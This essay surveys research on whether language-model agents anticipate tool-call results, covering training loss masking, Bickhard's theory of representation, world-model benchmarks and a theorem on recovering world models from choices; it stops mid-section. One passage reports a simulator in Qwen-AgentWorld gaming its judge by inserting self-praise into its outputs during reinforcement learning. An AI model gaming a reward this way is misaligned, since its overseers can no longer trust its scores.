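# Whether language-model agents anticipate the results of their tool calls and actions

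## What an agent does at each step and what would count as anticipating a result

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model act on a computer as well as write text. The model writes an action, such as a shell command or a click. Other software executes the action and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next action. A tool call is an action written in the fixed format that the software can execute, and an observation is whatever the software returns, such as a web page, a test log, an error message or a screenshot. Coding agents repair programs this way and web agents fill in forms, often over dozens of steps.

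It is hard to tell from outside whether the model forms any expectation of the observation before it acts. An agent might delete a folder after working out what will break, or because a deletion usually followed that sort of error message in the transcripts it learned from, and the log would be the same in both cases. The difference matters for predicting how an agent will cope with an unfamiliar situation and for judging whether it had foreseen the damage a command would do. It also bears on an older argument in philosophy about what a system must do before its inner states represent anything.

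### One step, from history to observation

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on a programmer's own machine. The program around the model, called the harness, combines instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request into a prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or part of one. The model then generates more tokens, which form either a message for the user or a tool call.

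In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model writes some reasoning, then calls the shell tool with `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again with the full prompt. Write h for the history up to the action, a for the action, and o for the observation that follows. Codex sends every query as a self-contained request, so the model does not wait while the command runs. Any expectation it had must survive in the text or in what the model computes from the text.

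For each token, the model computes a series of vectors called activations. Much of the evidence about prediction comes from one of these, the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) examines this vector to find what a coding agent represents about the program it is editing. The vector has 2,048 entries in both models studied. After the last layer, a model converts its residual stream vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the computation repeats. This process, next-token prediction, produces the reasoning, the tool call and the closing message to the user.

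Each position in the text draws only on the tokens before it, so any expectation the model computed while writing a tool call is still available at the next query, when the model processes the observation. For the same reason, one pass over a finished transcript produces a prediction of the next token at every position, as *Selective Rollout* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, explains. Some of those next tokens came from the environment, so in a weak sense every language-model agent can predict every observation, one token at a time, once the tool call is complete. It is harder to determine what the model anticipates before then.

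### What training rewards and what it leaves out

Pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general knowledge, rewards it for assigning high probability to the text that comes next. The training text includes terminal sessions, test logs, bug reports that include the patch at fault, and the source of web pages. A model that can work out what a command does will better predict the lines after it. Silva and colleagues similarly argue that a model can predict the next line of a function more easily if it has learned the syntax and semantics.

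Agent training changes the target. Builders commonly fine-tune the model on transcripts of good runs, so that it imitates the actions in them, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. In both stages they usually compute the loss (the quantity that training reduces) on the model's own tokens only. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, express the choice for the imitation stage as a weight λ:

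loss = −(S_act + λ · S_obs) / (N_act + λ · N_obs)

Here S_act is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the action tokens in a transcript, S_obs is the same sum for the observation tokens, and the two Ns are the corresponding token counts. Standard practice sets λ to zero, so the observation stays in the context as input, but training doesn't reward the model for predicting it. The omission is substantial, since observations made up about 45% of the tokens in the 50,000 terminal transcripts that Zhang and colleagues trained on.

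There are decent reasons for the mask. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, says tool outputs must contribute exactly zero to the loss, because the model did not write them and it makes no sense to reinforce or suppress them. It tells programmers to add checks that halt the run if the mask is faulty. *Selective Rollout* reports that without the mask, gradients spike when the environment emits unexpected text. For reinforcement learning, masking seems right. The update scales each token's log-probability by how well the run went, and it would make no sense to make a "page not found" message more probable because the run that met it happened to succeed. The case is weaker for imitation, where the loss on an observation is an ordinary prediction loss. Some recent work restores a loss on observations, either during imitation, as Zhang and colleagues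 do, or alongside reinforcement learning, as in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026).

Masking may also make the model lose some of what it knew. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested how well they could predict terminal output in 300 held-out transcripts after action-only training. Over most of the output, the action-only model did worse than the original model. Gradient measurements suggest that learning to imitate commands soon stopped helping the model predict their results. At the start of training, the updates that would improve action prediction and observation prediction pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated ones). Within 10 to 20 steps of a 781-step run, the similarity had become indistinguishable from noise. These are small models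 in one kind of environment, so the size of the loss may not hold elsewhere.

So an agent may have learned to predict results during pretraining, lost part of the skill since, and never been directly trained to use it. It may still use the skill, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal computation leads to successful actions, and forecasting a test result before choosing an edit is plausibly one of those computations. Silva and colleagues also point to post-training on execution traces and on feedback from compilers and test suites, which should encourage a model to track what its code does. The training objective alone therefore doesn't settle whether an agent anticipates results.

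### Bickhard's account of representation

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, built a theory of representation called interactivism around a very similar question. It starts from the problem that any agent must choose among several possible interactions. A bacterium barely has this problem, because what it detects simply triggers its movement. It keeps swimming while it moves up a sugar gradient and tumbles when it moves down. A frog that sees two flies, a worm and the shadow of a hawk has several options. Bickhard argues in *Interactivism* that the frog needs some internal indication of what it could do now, separate from actually doing it, so that it can select among those options.

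A system should generally select an interaction by how it would turn out, so Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, adds indications of outcomes. He takes the outcomes to be internal states that the system would enter, and an indication can be a simple pointer from an interaction to such a state. If the indications were descriptions of the outside world, the theory would be explaining representation by means of representation. When a frog flicks its tongue and ends up in a different state from the one indicated, the indication was false. That error is a fact inside the frog, so it can change what the frog does next without an observer having to establish it.

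Bickhard calls this property system-detectable error and says any theory of representation must allow for it. He argues against the common view that a state represents cows because cows cause it or because it carries information about cows. On that view, a representation exists only when the relationship holds, so it can never be mistaken. To make room for error, Jerry Fodor appealed to the way mistaken uses depend on correct ones, Ruth Millikan to evolutionary history and Fred Dretske to the history of learning. Bickhard replies that at best these proposals let an outside observer identify an error, since a frog, for example, has no access to its own ancestry. Yet animals correct themselves and learn from mistakes, so they must be able to detect at least some of their own errors.

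His objection applies to a popular way of studying language models. A researcher who trains a classifier to predict future test results from an agent's activations has found a correlation, but as an outside observer who has the labels. In Bickhard's terms, the activations would be in contact with a feature of the environment without yet having content about it. To have content, they would have to indicate how an available action would turn out, help select among actions, and be able to fail in a way that affects the agent's later processing. An agent that only imitates transcripts might have no such states. It could produce commands in response to its history much as a bacterium tumbles in response to a chemical gradient, though by a far more elaborate process.

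Even an agent that did all of it might not satisfy Bickhard. He allows that artificial agents such as robots could develop representation along the same path as animals. But he also holds that normativity, the sense in which an anticipation is wrong and not merely different from what happened, needs its own explanation, which he finds in particular kinds of processes far from thermodynamic equilibrium. Living things clearly involve such processes, but it isn't clear that a loop of queries to a server does. Philosophers who favour the informational theories he attacks may require much less and accept a decodable state as a representation. Experimenters can use the functional part of his account without settling that dispute, because they can test for possible actions, expected outcomes, selection and detectable failure.

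### Four kinds of prediction in one edit

In an invented example, a date-handling library has one failing test, for UTC times, and a passing test for local times. A coding agent is about to edit a helper function that both tests rely on. The edit will make the UTC test pass and the local one fail. The tool call applies the edit and runs the tests, so the log it returns will show both results.

It matters that the call runs the tests, because an edit on its own may return nothing informative even though it has changed the program. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a file without printing anything. The consequence appears only when a later command tries to read the file and gets an error. A model could correctly predict the blank output without predicting that the file would be gone. Anyone claiming that an agent anticipated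 "the result" has to specify which observation they mean and how many steps after the action it comes.

A researcher could pause the run, show the model the history and the proposed edit, and ask what the test log will show. The model's answer, for example that the UTC test will pass and the local test will fail, is an elicited prediction. A good answer shows that the model can work out the consequence when asked, but the agent may never consider the question unprompted. Some developers dedicate a model to making such predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that takes the interaction history and the current action and produces the next observation, with software engineering among its domains.

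A stated prediction is written into the agent's context before it acts. *ANTE* (2026) has a coding agent write a small structured block between its reasoning and its tool call, containing a summary of the situation, forecasts of the target test's result and whether the command will exit cleanly, and a decision to trust or abstain. A verifier then checks the forecast against the observation. In the date library, the agent could correctly forecast a pass for the UTC test, but the format would have no separate field for the local test that the edit is about to break, so that warning would have to go in the summary. The prediction can also come from a second model, which in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) describes the expected next observation in a few neutral sentences, with instructions not to tell the agent what to do.

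An encoded prediction is information about a future result that a researcher can decode from the activations before the result arrives, whether or not anyone has written the prediction down. Silva and colleagues define labels for this purpose. They label an edit a regression if any test that passed at the start of the task now fails, so the edit to the helper function counts as one. They label an edit partially correct only if fewer tests fail than at the start. Here one test failed before the edit and one fails after it, so the edit is not partially correct, even though it fixed the target test. Decoding both labels perfectly would therefore show that the edit broke something, but not that the target test now passes.

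Anticipation guides an agent when its expectation helps cause its choice, so that changing the expectation would change the choice. Here, the agent expects the local test to break, so it edits the code that calls the helper function instead, or adds a special case. An expectation can guide the agent even if it is wrong. Guidance also doesn't always steer the agent away from a predicted failure. In one of *ANTE*'s examples, the agent forecasts that a script will fail and runs it anyway, because the script is meant to reproduce the bug.

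The other three kinds can each occur without this one. An agent may write "this could break local times" and make the edit anyway. Its activations may carry the information without affecting any later computation. Conversely, an agent might be guided by an expectation it never writes down, or one it would describe badly if asked.

### When a prediction can guide an action

A prediction can guide an action only if it forms before the model has settled on that action. Once the tool call is complete, the harness executes it, and a prediction that forms later can only help the model notice a mismatch with the log, which may affect its next action. Every language model can predict the observation token by token, but this prediction comes too late to guide the call because it takes the finished call as input. A prediction that forms partway through a long call can still guide the rest of it. For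 example, one that forms at line ten of a forty-line edit can shape the remaining thirty lines.

A model may encode its choice of action well before it writes the tool call. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies tool use because the visible reasoning in that setting may justify a decision the model has already encoded. A forecast written in that reasoning would then appear before the call but too late to influence it.

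In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues report evidence that a web agent's activations carry early signals about its next action. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lists of the actions available on live web pages, and in 32.6% of 2,071 actions it named one that was not on the list. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one step where the model would make this error and one where it would not, the probe ranked the pair correctly 80% of the time (an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing). They take this as a sign that the model has already committed, which goes slightly beyond the evidence, since a probe could detect a tendency while the choice is still open. The result is still a reason not to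 assume that the model makes its decisions in the order it writes them. The probe reads the coming action rather than that action's result.

Even a timely prediction helps an agent choose between actions only if it differs between them. The agent needs p(o | h, a), the probability of an observation given the history and an action, for several values of a. Suppose the agent in the date library has two candidate edits. Changing the helper function breaks the local test with probability 0.8, and changing the calling code breaks it with probability 0.05. If the agent would choose the helper function 70% of the time, the overall probability that the local test breaks is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.58. A model could encode that figure accurately from the history alone, but the figure doesn't indicate which edit is less likely to break the test.

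A general forecast that trouble is likely could still change behaviour, for instance if the model had learned to reread the code whenever it made such a forecast. But that is closer to Bickhard's bacterium than to his frog, because detecting likely trouble triggers a response without any comparison of outcomes. The comparison need not be explicit. An agent that considers only one edit can meet the condition if it would have expected a different result from another edit, and if that difference would have affected whether it went ahead.

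Good choices alone don't show that an agent anticipates results. Reinforcement learning could teach an agent to avoid editing shared helper functions because such edits led to low reward in training. In the date library, it would then pick the better edit out of habit, without predicting the result of the local test.

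## Asking the model to predict the next web page or tool output

The most direct way to find out whether a model can anticipate a result is to ask it. A researcher records an agent's run in a real environment, picks one step, shows a model the history and the action, and asks it to predict the result. The researcher then compares the prediction with the observation the environment returned.

One recorded run yields many test items, because every step has its own history, action and real observation. Each item uses the real history, so a wrong prediction at step 5 doesn't carry over to step 6.

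Depending on the test, the model picks the true observation out of two candidates, writes the whole observation, or describes only what the action changes. Researchers can score the prediction by exact match with the text of the real observation, or use a judge model, which can accept different wording. They can also let an agent act with the predictions standing in for the real environment, then check whether what it does or learns there succeeds in the real one.

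*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) ran an early version of this test on GPT-4, using 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. Each game's state was written as a list of objects with properties. GPT-4 received the current state and an action, usually with a set of rules, and wrote the next state. When something changed, it was right at most 59.9% of the time. Its best accuracy was 77.1% on direct effects, such as a sink turning on when the player uses it, and 49.7% on knock-on effects, such as water then filling a cup in the sink. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures are out of date, but much newer models show a related gap between an action's immediate output and its later consequences.

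### Picking the true page from two

Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WOM*, tested the easiest form of the task, in which a model sees the current observation and the action, then chooses which of two observations came next. The steps came from the middle of successful and failed runs on WebArena, a set of web tasks, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The format follows that of WMA, a web agent that simulates the outcomes of possible actions.

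Guessing would score 50%. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B scored 77%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%. The published percentages fit a test of 100 items, which would give each score a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. All three models are clearly better than chance, but their order is less certain.

For the wrong candidate, Mei and colleagues used a built-in Python text-comparison tool to pick the most similarly worded observation from elsewhere in the same run, so the model couldn't simply reject a page from a different site. About half the pairs had a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still chose correctly in 83.7% of them. Oddly, Qwen did worst on the least similar pairs, at 61.1%, though that is probably only 11 correct out of 18.

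The larger weakness is that the wrong candidate doesn't show what a different action would have done. Suppose the agent is on a product page and clicks "Add to cart". The true observation is the same page with a confirmation banner, and the wrong one is a similar product page from five steps earlier. A model could pick the true one by noticing which product is on the screen, without considering the click. A harder wrong candidate would be the same product page after a click on "Add to wish list". To tell those two pages apart, the model has to know what each action does, and an agent needs the same knowledge to choose between the actions.

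Mei and colleagues also asked for complete plans, which a judge compared with procedures from tutorials. Only 50% to 65% of the plans matched, but 85% to 95% did when the model could read a relevant tutorial. They interpret the lower match rate as a failure to predict over long horizons, which is doubtful because a plan lists actions and no observations. A model may know what happens when someone opens a menu without knowing which menu contains the command.

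### Writing the observation in full

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set a much harder test. The models had to write the next observation in five text environments, along with a flag for whether the task had succeeded, and an answer counted as correct only if both matched exactly. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (simple science experiments), TextWorld (adventure games), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (calls to a wide range of software services).

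The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for a small model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on recorded steps from each environment.

| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.73 | 77.04 | 99.87 |
| SciWorld | 56.83 | 73.08 | 98.60 |
| TextWorld | 17.70 | 49.12 | 70.60 |
| WebShop | 58.80 | 56.65 | 79.05 |
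| StableToolBench | 0.00 | 0.00 | 48.90 |

Li and colleagues interpret Claude's rise on SciWorld as a sign that the model already knew much of how such environments work and adapted quickly. But the three examples also show the model how the environment phrases things, and exact match depends heavily on wording. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 13.06% on SciWorld, far below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 40.68%, but with three examples it reached 49.44%. GPT-5's low score without examples probably came from describing the right outcomes in the wrong words, rather than from understanding simple experiments that much worse than GPT-4o-mini did. Li and colleagues themselves call exact match a conservative lower bound in TextWorld, where several sentences can describe the same state.

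Examples helped less in the shop. Claude's score stayed in the mid-50s, and the six other models reached between 62% and 66%. Three examples can show how a results page looks, but not which products a new search will find. On StableToolBench, no prompted model matched a single output, and scores on a looser measure based on shared words stayed between 6% and 14%.

Fine-tuning made a big difference in every environment. The training sets ranged from 40,000 runs for each of the household, science and adventure environments to 160,000 single-step samples for StableToolBench. The fine-tuned model also handled new room layouts and new room types in ALFWorld, so it had learned more than a fixed set of floor plans. A 7-billion-parameter language model can therefore learn to predict how these environments respond when trained to, but the results don't show that an agent picks up the same skill from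 learning to act.

In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the predicting model received a full description of the starting state, which can include things an agent hasn't discovered yet, such as the contents of a closed drawer. It received no such description in the other three environments, which also had the most errors left after fine-tuning.

### From one step to a whole task

An agent that plans several steps ahead has to base later predictions on earlier ones, so errors can build up. Wang and colleagues estimated that at GPT-4's best score of 59.9% per step, less than 1% of simulations would still be correct after ten steps (0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). This estimate counts a simulation as wrong after any error, but a wrongly predicted price may do no harm if the agent never uses it.

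Li and colleagues measured the harm directly by letting an agent attempt a task inside the fine-tuned model's predictions, then replaying its actions in the real environment to check whether they worked. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's usual success rate to get a consistency ratio, where 1 means the agent lost nothing by working in the simulation. In WebShop, for example, GPT-4o normally succeeded on 29.36% of tasks, but only 16.51% of its replays succeeded, a ratio of 0.56.

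Averaged over seven agents, the ratio for the Qwen-based simulator was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. In TextWorld, 70.6% of the simulator's steps were exact matches. If errors were independent, only about 3% of ten-step simulations would be free of mismatches, yet the replays nearly always worked. Many of the mismatches must have been differences in wording or errors that didn't affect the outcome.

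The ratio can overstate a simulator's quality, though. GPT-4o-mini has a perfect ratio in ALFWorld, but it succeeded on only 7.69% of tasks in both conditions. Equal success rates also don't guarantee that it solved the same tasks.

Much of the trouble in WebShop came from the search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, so the simulator seems to have modelled how the shop worked but lacked its catalogue. The simulator also did worse with weak agents, whose odd actions were rare in training runs recorded from GPT-4o. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, training on runs from four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Poor predictions for odd actions are a concern because an agent would benefit most from a good prediction when it is about to make a mistake.

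A more demanding check is to train an agent in the simulation and then test it outside. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter web agent on predicted pages, and the agent then completed 31.0% of WebArena tasks. The simulator was a specially trained version of GPT-oss-120b. When the original GPT-oss-120b was used instead, the result fell to 20.9%, so the predictions clearly mattered. However, half of the training runs were real expert runs, and agents trained only on simulated runs tended to do worse than an agent that had only imitated experts. Simulations of four or five steps worked best, since longer ones accumulated invented content.

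### Judging predictions about software and tools

Exact matching doesn't work for much terminal output, because no model can predict details such as process numbers or the time of day. *Qwen-AgentWorld* therefore uses a judge model, GPT-5.2, to compare each predicted observation with the real one. The test has 2,170 steps from real runs in seven domains. The judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality (completeness without padding), and the five scores are averaged and rescaled to 100.

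The judge's instructions distinguish three kinds of content. Text that the history determines, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly. Facts about the machine that the history doesn't reveal, such as the version of a preinstalled compiler, need only be plausible. Process numbers, timestamps and similar values can be anything in the right format and range.

The table shows the best score in each domain among 16 models. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside services such as databases. For screens, the models read and predicted text descriptions of the interface, not images.

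| Domain | What the model predicts | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | Responses from files, databases and services | 70.10 | GPT-5.4 |
| Search | Search results and page extracts | 37.82 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |
| Terminal | Command output and the next prompt | 59.18 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Software engineering | File contents, edits and program output | 68.49 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |
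| Android | The next app screen | 61.74 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Web | The next page | 54.66 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Desktop | The next window | 70.20 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Search is the hardest domain by a wide margin, because the results depend on a huge and changing body of text outside the prompt. This is consistent with the WebShop result. Across all seven domains, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B averages 58.71, up from 54.74 before its training as a simulator, and GPT-5.4 averages 58.25.

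The score of 58.71 averages ratings on five dimensions, so it is not the percentage of predictions that were right. Factuality, which matters most for an agent, was the weakest dimension under every judge the developers tried, while format and consistency were the strongest. For example, a predicted test log might have the right layout and file names but show a pass where the real log has a failure. A judge might give it 5 for format, 5 for consistency, 4 for realism, 3 for quality and 1 for factuality. The prediction would still average 3.6 out of 5, even though it would mislead the agent.

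A simulator can also learn to fool its judge. During reinforcement learning, the simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* began inserting praise for its own output, such as a claim that the operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because this raised its scores. The developers responded by setting stricter rules for what had to match exactly and by basing a tenth of the reward on automatic checks.

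The three judges compared in the paper ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, although Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest. The order was less stable on a separate set of automatic checks that didn't use a judge. GPT-5.4 led those with 72.93%, and Qwen-AgentWorld-397B came fourth with 67.12%, although the paper's text puts it second. Qwen-AgentWorld-397B's half-point lead under the judge is therefore weak evidence that it is the best of the models.

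One experiment suggests that some of the skill transfers between environments. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on terminal data alone, a smaller model improved by 14.2 points on terminals, and also by 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on MCP tools. The developers attribute this to general knowledge of how environments respond. That is plausible for software engineering, but terminal data contains little information about what a search engine will return, so the gain on search may come more from learning to produce convincing-looking answers.

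### Predicting a program line by line

Python code allows a much stricter test, because an interpreter can record the exact state after each line. Meta's *CWM* (2025) presents Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on such recordings, including traces of more than 120 million functions. In each trace, the actions are lines of Python and the observations are the values of the local variables.

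*Debugging code world models* (2026) gives an example in which a function adds 1 to its argument x and stores the result as y. When the program calls the function with 3, the first state is x = 3. After the addition, the state shows y = 4 and an ellipsis for x, because x hasn't changed. The function then returns 4. The model predicts both the next line to run and the state that follows, so it has to track branches and loops as well as arithmetic.

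Meta reports 94.3% on the output part of CruxEval, a benchmark for predicting what a short Python function will return for a given input. *Debugging code world models* reports 85.0% for the same model on 800 problems, rising to 90.4% after an intervention, so the score depends a good deal on how the test is run. The model does well either way, but it has an advantage over a terminal simulator because the source code and input in its prompt fully determine the answer.

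However, the program determines which line comes next in these traces, so the model predicts the steps without choosing them. An agent considering an edit could use this skill to work out what each version of the code would do, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would.

Meta also trained the model on 3 million recorded runs of software agents, including failed ones. The actions in these runs were shell commands and file edits. *CWM* included a random half of the observations in the loss, whereas the standard practice is to ignore them all. It left out the other half because many observations were alike.

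### The copying problem

Most actions change very little of what is on the screen. Suppose an agent ticks a box on a web page, and 6 of the page's 200 lines change. A persistence baseline, which predicts that nothing will change, would get 194 lines (97%) right but miss all 6 changes.

A model that predicts 5 of the 6 changes correctly but garbles 5 of the lines it should have copied also gets 194 lines right. It therefore has the same line accuracy as the first model, which predicted none of the changes. Both models also fail exact match on the whole page. Scoring only the changed lines separates them, giving this model 5 out of 6 and the first model 0 out of 6.

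Exact match has a similar problem when some actions change nothing. If half the steps in a test leave the state as it was, the persistence baseline, which copies its input, scores 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore reported the two kinds of step separately. Given rules written by a person, GPT-4 predicted 59.9% of the changed states correctly and 63.5% of the unchanged ones. On an even mix it would score about 62%, only 12 points above the baseline.

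Copying is also a problem in training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* removed screen-based steps where nothing changed, because these taught the model to repeat the old screen regardless of the action. For tool responses that mostly echoed the request, *Qwen-AgentWorld* used only 5% of the response tokens in the loss during the first stage of training.

Ding and colleagues went further and trained their simulator to reason first and then describe in ordinary language what the action changes, rather than learn whole pages. The model then applies this description to the current page to produce the next one. WMA and another web agent, WebDreamer, also describe the expected results of actions in words. With this format, a model gets no credit for repeating the old page when the action changes something.

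On actions that changed only part of a page, the simulator's descriptions matched the reference descriptions 97% of the time. This figure measures the changes themselves, and it equals the one in the copying example only by coincidence. It may be slightly too high because the simulator is a fine-tuned copy of GPT-oss-120b, which wrote the reference descriptions after seeing both pages. The two models would tend to choose similar words.

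About 36% of the actions led to a completely different page, which the simulator could not predict by copying the current page or listing a few changes to it. A GPT-5 judge gave these predictions an average score of 3.4 out of 4 and found about 12% of them completely wrong. Predicting the wrong page is a more serious error than getting one line wrong, because every later step in the simulation starts from that page.

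Asking a model to write only what changes doesn't always make it better at predicting the changes. In Wang and colleagues' tests with human-written rules, this format raised GPT-4's score on unchanged states from 63.5% to 73.9% but lowered its score on changed states from 59.9% to 51.6%. With rules written by a language model, the score on changed states stayed almost the same. The format removes credit for copying the unchanged parts, but the model still has to predict what the action does.

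### Changes that the next observation doesn't show

A description of changes covers only what the next observation reveals, so it misses effects that produce no output, such as the file deletion in Long and colleagues' example. The command `rm -f cache.db` prints nothing even if the file never existed, because `-f` suppresses the error message. A researcher therefore has to ask about a later step, such as what happens when a script tries to open `cache.db`.

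Execution traces have the same limitation. *CWM* records local variables but not global variables or effects outside the program, so if a line of Python deletes a file, the deletion may not appear in the trace.

Some of the automatic checks in *Qwen-AgentWorld* test whether a model can predict observations that depend on something the agent changed earlier, such as a file it wrote and later reads. Even the best model on these items in the terminal domain, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 56.1%. On items where a command should produce an error, GPT-5.4 reached 88.7%. The two kinds of item differ in other ways too, so the need to track earlier changes may not explain the whole gap.

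The opposite problem arises when the observation depends on something that isn't in the history. Suppose an agent prints a configuration file it hasn't opened before, and half of all such files set the port to 8080 and half to 3000. The best predictor gives each port a probability of 0.5, and will be wrong half the time if it has to write out a single file. Its errors come from missing information, and an agent could reasonably expect "a port number" without expecting either value. A fair test would score the model's probabilities, or at least accept any plausible value, as the Qwen judge does for details of the machine.

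Developers can also supply the missing information by describing the starting state in the prompt. *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists facts such as the installed packages and the file layout, and reports that agents gain less from training in the simulation when the prompt has too little of this detail. Describing the state this way is sensible for building a simulator, but it is a problem for studying an agent, because the predicting model then has more information than the agent had when it chose the action.

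### Predictions on request and predictions during a run

The simulator can know far more than the agent. In the search domain of *Qwen-AgentWorld*, it has the answer the agent is looking for and must avoid revealing it in the search results. Its ability to predict those results therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have foreseen them. To test that, a researcher would have to ask the same model that runs the agent to predict the results from only what the agent had seen.

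Even then, the question itself may prompt work that the agent would never do. Qwen-AgentWorld reasons at length before it predicts. In 129 of its reasoning traces, the developers counted 1,347 places where it wrote "Wait!" and rechecked an intermediate conclusion. When it had to predict the output of `wc -c`, a command that agents run so that they don't have to count the bytes in a file themselves, it went through the text character by character, including the invisible line breaks, and reached the correct total of 53.

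An agent that predicts the output poorly when asked may still have expectations about it. For example, it might expect a test to fail, and choose its edit accordingly, without being able to reproduce the test log word for word.

Models sometimes predict results during a task without a researcher asking. In one example from *CWM*, the model writes a solution to a programming problem, makes up inputs, and compares the outputs it expects with the program's actual outputs. Meta hadn't trained it directly to do this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes an agent that had to set up a mailing list. It reasoned that the mail server would reject an unknown recipient before checking the delivery settings, so it changed the list of recipients instead. The same model without simulator training expected the delivery settings to be enough, and ran out of time.

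The developers tried to measure how accurate such predictions were in runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. They looked for steps where the agent's reasoning explicitly predicted the next result, and compared the prediction with what happened. Training the model as a simulator raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. The agent made these predictions before acting and with only the information it had, so they are more direct evidence of anticipation than any score on a simulation benchmark. But the calculation leaves out every step where the agent wrote no prediction, so an agent that predicted a result once in fifty steps could score as well as one that did so every time. *ANTE* avoids this problem by requiring a prediction at each step, although the agent is then predicting because it has to.

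The coding agent working on the date library could therefore predict both test results correctly when asked. It might have foreseen that its edit would break the local test and made it anyway, or it might have made the edit without considering that test.

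## Inferring a predictive model from the agent's choices

A researcher can also look for predictions by studying only the agent's choices, without asking it to predict anything. A single good choice may be habit, but an agent that chooses well for many different goals must somehow take account of how its environment behaves. A researcher may then be able to infer how the environment behaves from the agent's choices taken together.

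Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a rich enough set of multi-step goals, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. A transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It is the same kind of quantity as the p(o | h, a) that an agent needs to compare actions, with states in place of histories and observations. Richens and colleagues call any approximation of these transition probabilities with bounded error a world model.

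### Conditions on the environment and the agent

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states must not change over time. The agent must see the current state in full and be able to get from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic policy, a function that takes the history and a goal and returns an action. How it was built or trained doesn't matter.

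A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can include alternative sequences joined by "or". For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is three here.

The theorem measures competence by regret, meaning how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

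P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. On a very hard goal that the best agent achieves 5% of the time, 4.5% is enough.

### Recovering one probability from ten presses

Suppose a button turns on a light with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to recover that number without pressing the button. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

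- step left, then press the button ten times and have it work at most k times; or
- step right, then press the button ten times and have it work more than k times.

The first step commits the agent to one alternative, so it amounts to a bet on how often the button works. The observer records that step, then resets the agent and repeats the question with a different k. The table shows the chance of winning each bet for the most informative values of k.

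| k | Works at most k times | Works more than k times | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The best agent switches from right to left between k = 6 and k = 7. The switch marks the median number of successes, 7 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.70. Richens and colleagues' published algorithm subtracts half a success before dividing by 10, so it returns 0.65. A perfect agent would switch at the same place for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so ten presses can't narrow the estimate further.

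A less competent agent may switch at a different value of k, but only if δ is fairly large. At k = 7 the wrong bet wins 0.38 / 0.62, or 62%, as often as the right one, so an agent with δ below 0.38 can't choose it. To recover the whole world model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

### How the error shrinks

Richens and colleagues give this bound on the error of the estimate P̂, where P is the true probability and n is the goal depth:

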